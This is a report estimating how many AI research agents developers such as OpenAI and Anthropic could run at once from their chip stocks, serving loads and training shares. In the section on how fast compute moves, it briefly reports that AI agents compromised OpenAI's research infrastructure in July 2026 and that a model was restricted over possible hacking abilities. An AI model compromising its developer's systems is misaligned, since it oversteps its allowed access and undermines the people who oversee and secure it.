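# How many AI research agents a developer could run at once, estimated from its compute

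## The question and the quantities involved

An AI research agent is a program that uses a large AI model to carry out steps of AI research with little supervision. It writes code, launches experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable models use such agents in their own research, but outsiders mostly cannot see how many. Outsiders can more easily estimate how many chips a developer has, using evidence such as electricity capacity, cloud bills and company filings. Because agents need chips to run, that estimate gives an upper limit on how many agents the developer could run at once.

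Outsiders can now estimate developers' hardware fairly well. For *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated the computing power of five American developers from power figures, financial filings, analysts' reports and its own study of large data centres. Developers' internal use of AI is harder to track. They put new models to work on their own research first, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that substantial automation could happen without anyone outside noticing. Some companies voluntarily publish figures on their internal use, but Chan and colleagues judge the coverage incomplete and uneven.

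A developer's chips limit how many agents it can run, and that limit matters because agents could greatly increase the labour that goes into AI research. A leading developer employs thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do AI research at expert level, at running costs like today's, a single developer's chips could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Those agents would help build better models, which would form a larger and abler workforce, and AI progress might speed up sharply. The speedup might also be much smaller than the number of agents implies, because extra researchers help only as far as research can be split into useful tasks done in parallel. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* develops this point.

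### Chips, tokens and agents

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at once, as large AI models require. Nvidia, Google and Amazon all design AI chips, but the chips differ so much in power that a simple count is a poor measure of total computing power. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers (a low-precision format) by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds of an H100e, since it performs 1,299 trillion operations a second against the H100's 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*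 (2026).

A developer's compute stock is all the chips it can use at a given date, whether it owns or rents them, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e). OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind can use only part of what Google owns.

H100e is a slightly awkward unit for counting agents because it measures peak arithmetic, and the number of agents a chip can serve also depends on its memory. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch AI combined chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI models, and found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. On those figures, the average H100e could support about 1.8 times as many agents at the end of the year as at the start, so a conversion rate from H100e to agents goes out of date quickly.

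Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates 0.75 words per token, so a 300-word page is about 400 tokens. An agent does everything by producing tokens, including reasoning, writing code and sending requests to other programs, so tokens are a convenient measure of how much it does.

A developer divides its chips among training, inference and experiments. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on large amounts of data until the model performs well. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, by applying what it learnt in training to a given input (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). Experiments test whether researchers' ideas work, and are often small training runs done before the final training run, which produces a released model.

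Research agents fall under more than one of these headings. Running an agent is inference, just like running a chatbot for customers, but the developer does it for research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a mathematical model of automated AI research, explicitly warns that its "compute" means the inference compute that runs automated researchers, because most people take the word to mean training compute. The experiments that agents launch also need chips, so a developer that used every chip to run agents would have a great many researchers but no compute to test their ideas.

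In this report, a running agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, the definition used in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). If one session hands work to ten others and keeps working itself, there are eleven running agents. A session that sits idle for six hours while an experiment finishes is not running during that time, and the chips can serve another session, so a developer may have many more sessions open than agents running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead defines an AI agent by its ability to plan, work through multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. That definition doesn't determine how many agents are running, because a single model can run as one agent or as a million.

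### From chips to researchers

With these terms the calculation fits in two lines:

> running agents = compute stock × share left for research agents × agents per chip

> researcher-equivalents = running agents × hours factor × output per agent-hour relative to a human hour

Li and Bye multiply a projected number of chips by the number of agents each chip can run. This gives the number of agents the whole industry's hardware could support. Estimating the number for a single developer also requires the share of its compute that runs research agents, rather than serving customers, training models or running experiments. Agents per chip is the number of agents that one H100-equivalent (H100e) can run at once, and it is defined only for a specified model at a specified speed.

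The second line turns agents into human labour. The hours factor is 4.2, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them. Only the last factor requires a judgement about how good the agents are. It is the output of an hour of agent work divided by the output of an hour of a human researcher's work.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100,000 H100e and uses 10% of them, or 10,000, for research agents. If each H100e can run 5 agents, the developer can run 50,000 at once. Running around the clock, they work as many hours in a week as 210,000 full-time employees. If an hour of agent work produces a tenth as much as an hour of human work, the agents produce as much as 21,000 full-time researchers.

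The last step implicitly assumes that agents can do all research work, only more slowly or less well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes efficiency, the output that a unit of compute yields on a task AI can perform, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. The formula above includes only efficiency. If the hypothetical agents could write and debug code but could not judge which experiment was worth running, the developer would have 21,000 researchers' worth of coding and debugging but would still rely on its human staff to choose experiments. Epoch AI likewise limited its October 2025 estimate of how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy to tasks that AI could already do.

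A count of agents is nearly meaningless without their speed. More inference compute can run more copies of a model or give each copy more compute, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes before assuming that all of it goes into more copies. To a first approximation, a chip that produces 500 tokens a second can run five agents at 100 tokens a second or ten agents at 50. Each of the ten does half as much work in an hour, so the total in researcher-equivalents is the same. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects about a million copies running at 50 times human thinking speed on 6% of a leading company's compute.

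Some estimates avoid the problem by not counting agents. Chan and colleagues divide the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens that correspond to one researcher's working day, and Epoch AI's 2025 estimate uses much the same method. Speed cancels out of this calculation. The other underlying factors remain in a different arrangement, with a small difference in the hours factor. Comparing 24 hours of machine time with 8 hours of human time implies a factor of 3, which ignores the human's weekends.

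### An upper bound and a best estimate

The same formula can give quite different results depending on the values chosen for its factors. For a best estimate, the estimator gives each factor the value they think most likely or, better, a range of values with probabilities attached. Epoch AI uses such ranges to estimate compute stocks. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, computes the result, repeats this many times and reports the median. The 5th and 95th percentiles give a 90% range, meaning the estimator thinks there is a one in ten chance that the true value lies outside it.

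For an upper bound, every factor takes its largest plausible value. The table continues the invented example.

| Factor | Best estimate | Largest plausible value |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stock | 100,000 H100e | 150,000 H100e |
| Share left for research agents | 10% | 50% |
| Agents per chip | 5 | 10 |
| **Running agents** | **50,000** | **750,000** |
| Hours factor | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Output per agent-hour (human hour = 1) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
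| **Researcher-equivalents** | **21,000** | **1,575,000** |

Each change in the right-hand column is plausible on its own, but together they make the bound 75 times the best estimate. The bound is not a forecast. If each of the four uncertain factors has a 5% chance of exceeding its "largest plausible" value, and the factors are independent, the chance that all four do so is about one in 160,000.

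The bound of 750,000 would be enough to reject a claim that this developer was running two million research agents, without any knowledge of what goes on inside the company. It does not support a claim that the developer runs 700,000 agents, or 7,000, because the chips would permit either number.

A bound can also be looser than necessary if it combines the largest values of two factors that may be incompatible. A chip can run far more agents on a small model than on a large one. Li and Bye find that the same hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on models that need less compute. The agents on smaller models presumably do worse research. If a bound combines the agents per chip of a small model with the output per agent-hour of the best one, it is still valid, but no developer could come near it. It is better to choose the model first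 and then take the largest plausible values for that model.

### How the errors multiply

Because the estimate is a product of several factors, their errors multiply. Suppose the best estimate is 100,000 researcher-equivalents and each of the four uncertain factors could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction. The true figure would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times higher, or 8.1 million, if all four were 3 times too low, and 81 times lower, or about 1,200, if all four were 3 times too high.

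Errors rarely all fall in the same direction. When they are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The standard way to combine them is to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, then add the squares of the errors and take the square root of the sum. Four equal errors then combine into one that is √4 = 2 times as large on the logarithmic scale, so four factors of 3 become a single factor of 3² = 9 either way. The range shrinks to between about 11,000 and 900,000, which is still wide but narrow enough to reason with.

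Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute stock at the end of 2024 by dividing the company's rate of spending on cloud computing by the price of renting one H100e for a year. It put the spending at $3.58 billion a year, with a 90% range of $2.73 billion to $4.47 billion, and the price at $1.95 an hour, with a range of $1.51 to $2.52. Each input is uncertain by a factor of about 1.3 either way. Pairing the extremes would give a range of 124,000 to 338,000 H100e. Epoch AI's simulation gave a narrower range of 145,000 to 298,000, with a median of 209,000. That is a factor of about 1.4 either way, almost exactly what the rule for independent errors predicts.

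The assumption that errors in the different quantities are independent holds only in part for agents. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Including them might raise the chip stock by up to a quarter, but OpenAI probably could not use those chips for research, so the share available for agents would fall correspondingly and the number of agents would not change. Errors can also reinforce each other. A developer with unusually good engineers might fit more agents onto each chip and also get more work out of each agent, so an outsider who underrated those engineers would underestimate both.

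The largest single error usually determines the width of the final range. Epoch AI's 90% ranges for the compute stocks of five developers at the end of 2025 are all within a factor of about 1.6 either way, whereas its estimate of OpenAI's digital workers, with a median of 7 million, runs from 400,000 to around 300 million. Chan and colleagues' range of 2 million to 200 million researchers comes entirely from a tenfold uncertainty in each direction about one quantity, the number of tokens equivalent to a researcher's day of work. If output per agent-hour is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the other three quantities by a factor of 1.5 each, the combined error is a factor of about 11. Knowing the other three exactly, including the compute stock, would reduce it only to 10.

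## How much compute the developer has

The calculation starts from the compute stock, but no leading developer publishes a list of its chips, so the table gives estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026. Epoch AI made these estimates using the repeated random draws (a Monte Carlo simulation) described earlier.

| Developer | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
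|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
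| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Chip counts at two large sites |

Meta Superintelligence Labs is Meta's AI research division, and SpaceXAI is the developer that was called xAI until SpaceX bought it. OpenAI has the highest median, but its range overlaps so much with DeepMind's that either could have had more compute. SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because it has stated how many chips it runs at its two Colossus sites near Memphis, Tennessee. Those chips come to about 554,000 H100e, and Epoch AI adds roughly 60,000 for smaller sites and rented capacity.

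Epoch AI counts a developer as "using" a chip if the developer can run work on it, even if the chip sits idle overnight. That suits an upper bound, since an idle chip could be running agents.

### From gigawatts to H100 equivalents

Electrical power is good evidence of how much compute a developer has because a data centre cannot run more chips than its supply allows, and outsiders know roughly how much power each type of chip draws. An H100 in a standard server draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the server's other parts. Networking and similar equipment add about 14%, bringing the total to about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt can run roughly 690,000 H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200, a Blackwell chip, draws about 2,090 watts on the same basis but can do as much computation as 2.53 H100s. A gigawatt of GB200s therefore provides about 1.21 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

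OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity at the end of three successive years, but not which chips it rents. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. It also assumes that older chips stay in use, because OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on contracts of several years. The table compares the resulting chip stocks with the power figures, and its last two columns are calculated by division.

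| End of year | Power | Compute stock (H100e) | H100e per gigawatt, whole fleet | H100e per gigawatt added that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515,000 | – |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643,000 | 708,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917,000 | 1,044,000 |

Over two years OpenAI's electrical power grew 9.5-fold and its computing power about 17-fold. Computing power grew faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The 2023 fleet included many A100s, the generation before the H100. The capacity OpenAI added in 2024 has almost the same computing power per watt as a fleet of H100s, and the capacity it added in 2025 falls between the H100 and the GB200, as a mixture of the two would. The number of agents OpenAI could run per gigawatt probably grew even faster than its computing power per gigawatt, since Li found that capacity for running agents has grown faster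 than 8-bit computing power.

The largest uncertainty is whether OpenAI's figure in gigawatts refers to IT power, which is what the computing equipment draws, or to the power of the whole facility, which includes cooling and is 1.1 to 1.7 times as large. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on IT power, since the technology industry usually quotes it. If OpenAI meant facility power, the 2025 estimate could be as low as just over 1 million H100e.

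OpenAI's spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025. Dividing spending by rental prices, as Epoch AI did to estimate Anthropic's 2024 stock, gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from power. This agreement lends the estimates some support because the two methods share few inputs. The estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI trusts the power method more because the spending method has to convert a whole year's bill into a rate on one date, then divide by a price that OpenAI does not publish.

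The power figure for Anthropic is second-hand. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI treats this figure cautiously, giving a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. Roughly half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754,000 H100e per gigawatt, compared with 977,000 for the Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of the fleet. The average is about 865,000 H100e per gigawatt, so 1.38 gigawatts gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the median only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

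The other evidence on Anthropic is mixed. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, and a second site in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, held about 200,000 more. With the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rents elsewhere, a total above 1 million H100e looks reasonable. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025, $6.8 billion, was only 42% of OpenAI's, whereas in the memo its power was about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI lists two possible explanations without choosing between them: Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or it paid less per unit of compute.

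### Compute a developer uses and compute a company owns

The number of chips a developer owns is a poor guide to how much compute it can use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips, so counting only owned chips would put them near zero. For Google, the count would be too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google owns around 5 million H100e, which is about a quarter of the world's total and three times what DeepMind uses.

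Google had not yet installed all the chips it had bought, and Epoch AI estimates that about 69% were running, or 3.42 million H100e. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, its business of renting computing to other firms. Epoch AI then makes informed guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half, mostly to serve businesses that pay for Google's Gemini models, and 57% of the other half. Together these shares come to 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100e. The two guesses account for much of the width of DeepMind's range.

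Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 1.7 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that slightly more than half of the running compute went to Meta's research division and the rest to the systems that choose posts and advertisements for users.

The right number for an upper bound depends on the claim being tested. For a claim about what DeepMind can run on the chips Google allots to it, the natural choice is 2.55 million, the top of Epoch AI's range. If the claim is about what Google could do by putting research agents ahead of everything else, the limit is closer to the 3.4 million running chips, minus those under contract to outside customers.

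Cloud companies also run Anthropic's models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for the chips used for this, so its compute figure includes them, while OpenAI's figure probably excludes such chips. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic may not be able to move them to research, in which case its figure is slightly too high for estimating how many research agents it could run.

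Since May 2026 some developers have also rented compute from each other. SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. It also agreed to rent 110,000 Nvidia chips, probably another 280,000 H100e, to Google from October. These chips belong in the tenant's stock, because taking SpaceX's capacity from its filings and Anthropic's from its contracts would count the same machines twice. Epoch AI puts the SpaceX fleet at around 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026, with about 1.1 million of that available to SpaceXAI before the Google deal began.

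For an upper bound on the number of agents, overestimating the developer's compute stock is less serious than underestimating it. Counting a parent company's whole fleet, chips not yet installed, or chips rented to a rival loosens the bound but leaves it valid. If the stock is underestimated, the developer might be running more agents than the supposed maximum. An estimator can underestimate the stock by overlooking a rental contract or by applying an old ratio of H100e to gigawatts to a fleet of newer chips. The most common cause is probably an outdated figure. OpenAI's stock grew about fourfold in a year, and at that pace a six-month-old figure is half the current one.

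### The stock in late 2026

By that reasoning, the December 2025 estimates are now far too low. Epoch AI has not published a formal estimate for the end of 2026, but there is enough evidence for a rough one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, and infers from them about fourfold growth in H100e.

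In a power-based estimate, OpenAI would have added 3.1 to 4.1 gigawatts during 2026. If the new chips match the GB200's 1.21 million H100e per gigawatt, that adds 3.8 to 5.0 million H100e, for a total of 5.5 to 6.7 million. If OpenAI's compute instead grew fourfold, the total would be about 7 million.

Estimating the fleet from spending requires a rental price. Three-year rentals cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025, and rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. At $2 an hour, $50 billion rents an average of 2.9 million H100e over the year, and at $1.50 it rents 3.8 million. Because the fleet grew throughout the year, its size in December is well above its average. Growth at a steady rate from 1.74 million would give a year-end stock of about 4.4 million at $2 an hour and 7 million at $1.50. The best estimate for OpenAI in December 2026 is about 5.5 million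 H100e, which is consistent with both methods. The largest plausible value is 8 million, which leaves some room for chips that do more computation per watt than the GB200.

Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put its compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported from the company's share prospectus that it spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter.

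Anthropic's chip count must have grown less than its compute bill between those two quarters. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors compute on short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts spending on short-term compute at about $5 billion, half of the quarter's total.

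SpaceX's deal with Google gives an idea of how high 2026 prices can go. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour, three times the price of a long contract a year earlier. If Anthropic paid that rate for the short-term half of its compute and $1.50 for the rest, its $10 billion would rent about 2 million H100e for the quarter, with about 0.5 million from the first $5 billion and 1.5 million from the second. At $1.50 throughout, it would rent 3 million. The 2 million figure is also plausible given Anthropic's known hardware. Its 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025, the roughly 200,000 that Amazon added in Indiana in the first half of 2026, and the 280,000 at Colossus 1 total about 1.7 million, not counting any other new capacity.

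Both companies have also announced far larger sums, but these are mostly for future years, so they don't help estimate how many agents either company can run in 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI raised the compute target it gives investors from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with some contracts beginning as late as 2031.

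If Anthropic's compute kept growing fourfold a year after the third quarter, it would have grown from 2–3 million H100e to about 3–4.5 million by early December. The outside forecast of 5–6 gigawatts implies 4.3–5.2 million H100e at the efficiency of Anthropic's 2025 fleet. The best estimate is about 4 million H100e, which lies between the midpoints of these two ranges, and 6 million is a reasonable upper estimate.

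## How much is left after product serving and training

OpenAI's roughly 5.5 million H100e and Anthropic's 4 million have to cover everything the two companies do with AI. Research agents and experiments share the chips left over from serving customers and a final training run.

### Serving customers

OpenAI's split between research and serving customers is the best documented. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI OpenAI compute spend* summarises an estimate, based on press reports, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference for customers, so research took about 71%. In 2025 the two were roughly equal, and Epoch AI puts the research half at about $8 billion, or some 900,000 H100e at the end of the year. Spending is a fair approximation of chip use here, since a company pays for a rented chip by the hour whatever runs on it. Although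 the research share fell, OpenAI's total compute grew so fast that its research compute still roughly tripled.

Anthropic put a larger share of its compute spending into research in 2025. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models, about 60% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill, which leaves about $2.7 billion for serving customers.

Estimates for Google DeepMind conflict. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's accounts, with little confidence, that DeepMind used around 1 million H100e for research at the end of 2025, or a little over 60% of its estimated total. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at about 40% of all Google's compute. That would be nearly 1.4 million H100e, leaving only about 200,000 of Epoch AI's total for DeepMind to serve Gemini. Either SemiAnalysis's share is too high or Epoch AI's total is too low.

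Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how it splits its compute in 2026, but Anthropic's securities filing sets some limits on its split. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a market research firm, gives compute and infrastructure expenses of $9.86 billion for the third quarter, against revenue of $16.96 billion. The expense covers both research and serving customers, so the research share depends on how much Anthropic spends on compute for serving customers per dollar of revenue. The table gives the research share for four possible values of that spending.

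| Serving compute per dollar of revenue | Serving customers, Q3 2026 | Left for research and training | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $3.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 66% |
| $0.30 | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 48% |
| $0.40 | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |
| $0.50 | $8.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |

In 2025 Anthropic spent about $0.59 on serving compute per dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving customers would have used up the whole compute bill in the third quarter of 2026, so the serving cost per dollar must have fallen. In the top row it falls by two thirds in under a year, which seems a lot. The bottom row leaves research only slightly more than the $1 billion a quarter it averaged in 2025, which is hard to believe when the total compute bill has grown several-fold. The middle rows are the most plausible, and they put the research share at about 40%.

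The best available guess for OpenAI is still the 2025 figure of one half, though it may be a little high if the share kept falling. An upper bound on agents should use about 70% for both companies, which was OpenAI's share in 2024 and is slightly more than the top row of the table.

### Final training runs

Final training runs, which produce the released models, took a minority of research compute spending at the three companies that Denain and Wu (2026) compared in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes the Chinese results as "less than 30%", but that figure covers only two small companies,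 and OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much on research compute as either.

Denain and Wu estimated how many arithmetic operations a final run needed and divided that by the speed a chip achieves in practice to get chip-hours. They multiplied the chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and compared the resulting cost with the company's research spending one quarter earlier, because a developer pays for a model's research months before releasing it.

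The assumed training speeds are a weak point. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in ordinary training. For reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well, their main text assumes 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%. A run heavy in reinforcement learning would cost noticeably more on the appendix's figures. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of its estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%, close to the other two companies, although Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they could not also remove Hailuo's part of the research spending.

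OpenAI's 10% is the only figure for a leading developer, and it is two years old. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that developers are now concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning, and that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. It isn't clear whether this shift raised or lowered the share going to final runs, since reinforcement learning also takes a lot of experimenting. A best estimate of 10% still seems reasonable, with 25% as a cautious alternative.

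These are also averages over a year. A developer that uses 10% of its research compute on final runs might use 40% for three months and none for the other nine. An upper bound for a particular date should therefore assume that no final run is under way.

### Experiments

Subtracting 10% of OpenAI's research half for final training runs leaves 45% of its total stock, or about 2.5 million H100e in December 2026. In 2024, OpenAI used nearly all of the same portion of its compute for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models it never released. Research agents are a new use of this compute, and they take chips away from experiments.

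Agents also create more demand for experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in August 2026, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. Use of coding agents rose over the same period, but OpenAI's compute also grew a lot, so agents may not explain all of the increase. OpenAI expects compute to limit research more as agents remove other bottlenecks. If so, the chips used for experiments will become more valuable as agents improve, and a developer will be less willing to run agents on them instead. The best way to divide compute between agents and experiments depends on how much an extra agent and an extra experiment would each add to progress.

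Denain and Wu note that research keeps chips less busy than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Agents could use some of that idle time, though probably not much, because a researcher who reserves a thousand chips usually wants all of them ready when the next job starts.

### Where the categories overlap

Reinforcement learning complicates this estimate most. To train a coding model this way, a developer runs a very large number of sessions in which the model writes code, calls tools and responds to errors. Each session counts as a running agent, but its purpose is to train the model. An outsider who learnt that a developer was running 500,000 sessions could not tell from that number how many were doing research. Synthetic data raises the same problem, since a developer makes it by running a model.

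The overlap makes it easier to move chips. A cluster that runs practice sessions for reinforcement learning already has the model loaded and the software for tool use in place, so switching it to research agents mostly means giving the model different tasks. A cluster in the middle of ordinary training would need more changes.

Customer demand also varies over the day, so a developer that buys enough chips for the busiest hour has some to spare at night. If, for example, it sets aside 60% of its stock for serving and the average load is three quarters of the peak, the idle capacity would average 15% of the stock, several times what research agents probably use now. Agents suit these hours well because they can stop in the morning and resume in the evening.

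Developers already try to sell their idle off-peak capacity, however. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. Anthropic also discounts batch processing, which is for work that can wait. The better these measures work, the less idle capacity is left for research.

Developers prefer to use their newest chips for large training runs, which link thousands of chips that must keep pace with one another. A single request to a model needs only a few chips, so the older ones could go to agents. But long agent sessions depend heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, which is what newer generations have improved most. Agents running on older chips would therefore get less capacity than their share of the stock in H100e suggests.

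Moving work between chips from different makers is harder still. Forlini reports that Anthropic built its own software layer to assign work across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, and that this took "years of significant investment".

### Three meanings of "net"

The compute available for research agents can be defined in three ways, and the results differ by a factor of about 20. The current share is what research agents use today. The reachable share is what the developer could give them within weeks by cutting back other research, without taking chips from customers. The whole stock is all of the developer's compute, including the chips that serve customers. The table gives rough values for OpenAI in December 2026.

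| Version | Share of compute stock | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Current share | about 5% | 0.3 million |
| Reachable share, half of the pool kept for experiments | about 22% | 1.2 million |
| Reachable share, all experiments stopped | about 45% | 2.5 million |
| Whole stock | 100% | 5.5 million |

The current share is the least certain, because no developer publishes it. The 5% is a guess, close to the 6% that AI 2027 projects, and 2% or 10% would not be very surprising. The current share is the right one for estimating how much agents contribute to research now, but it cannot serve as an upper bound, because a developer can raise it without buying more chips.

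The two reachable figures use best estimates of the other shares. An upper bound should assume the 70% research share, with no final run under way and no experiments. That would make 70% of the stock reachable, though no sensible developer would run its research that way for long.

### How fast compute moves

OpenAI published unusually direct evidence on this in September 2026. After discovering on July 20 that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the software service in which it ran training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. On August 7, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the allocation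 to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

The 17.2% rise in the other models' compute equals 85% of the 59.2% fall in Astra's only if the other models started with about 2.9 times as much compute. Astra-class models therefore had about 25% of the total before the new restrictions and about 10% a week later. During that week, about 13% of the total moved from Astra-class models to the others, and the total shrank by only about 2%.

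This is good evidence that research compute is flexible, but it covers a narrow case. OpenAI analysed only reinforcement learning, so the chips moved from training one model to training another, which is about the easiest switch to make. OpenAI calls the pattern "consistent with substitution" and adds that researchers reported finding other uses for the compute. The starting point was also unusual, because from July 20 to August 6 most of the Astra work, measured by chips, tested new safety and security measures. Some of that work may have been due to end anyway.

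In July, by contrast, reinforcement learning compute dropped sharply when OpenAI brought back its training service with tighter restrictions and teams had to rebuild their workflows. Compute seems to move within days if the software stays the same, but more slowly if the software has to change. Research agents can use much of the same software as reinforcement learning, so a few weeks seems a fair allowance for moving compute to them.

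These figures don't measure how quickly a developer could move chips from serving customers to research. Contracts would delay the move less than one might expect. Sacra puts Anthropic's contracted future revenue at $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than its sales in one quarter, and 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay for what they use. Anthropic might still be unable to redirect the chips on which cloud companies run its models, perhaps a tenth of its compute.

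### What it costs to take chips from customers

Most signs suggest that developers have less serving capacity than customers want, so diverting some of it to research agents would probably cost them revenue. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the industry was not buying enough compute as of April 2026 to meet full demand, even with record investment.

Epoch AI tried to measure the gap in May. It estimated how fast Nvidia's newest chips could run Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model with published weights, and checked its estimates against real tests. All the chips of that generation in the world at the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens of input, which resemble long agent sessions. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second by taking the token use of engineers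 at Meta and Apple and extending it to every software engineer who uses AI daily.

At the end of 2025, there was ample capacity for short requests and quite possibly too little for long ones. Epoch AI expects supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year, but its proxies for demand have been growing about tenfold a year. If both trends held, demand would roughly triple relative to supply every year. Epoch AI acknowledges that the proxies are crude. They mix small models with large ones, and cheaper models may absorb much of the growth in demand.

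Epoch AI also predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models. Anthropic cut its prices, and estimated that the cuts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The shortage instead raised what Anthropic paid for chips, since half of its compute bill that quarter went on expensive short-term capacity, which it probably wouldn't have bought if it had chips to spare.

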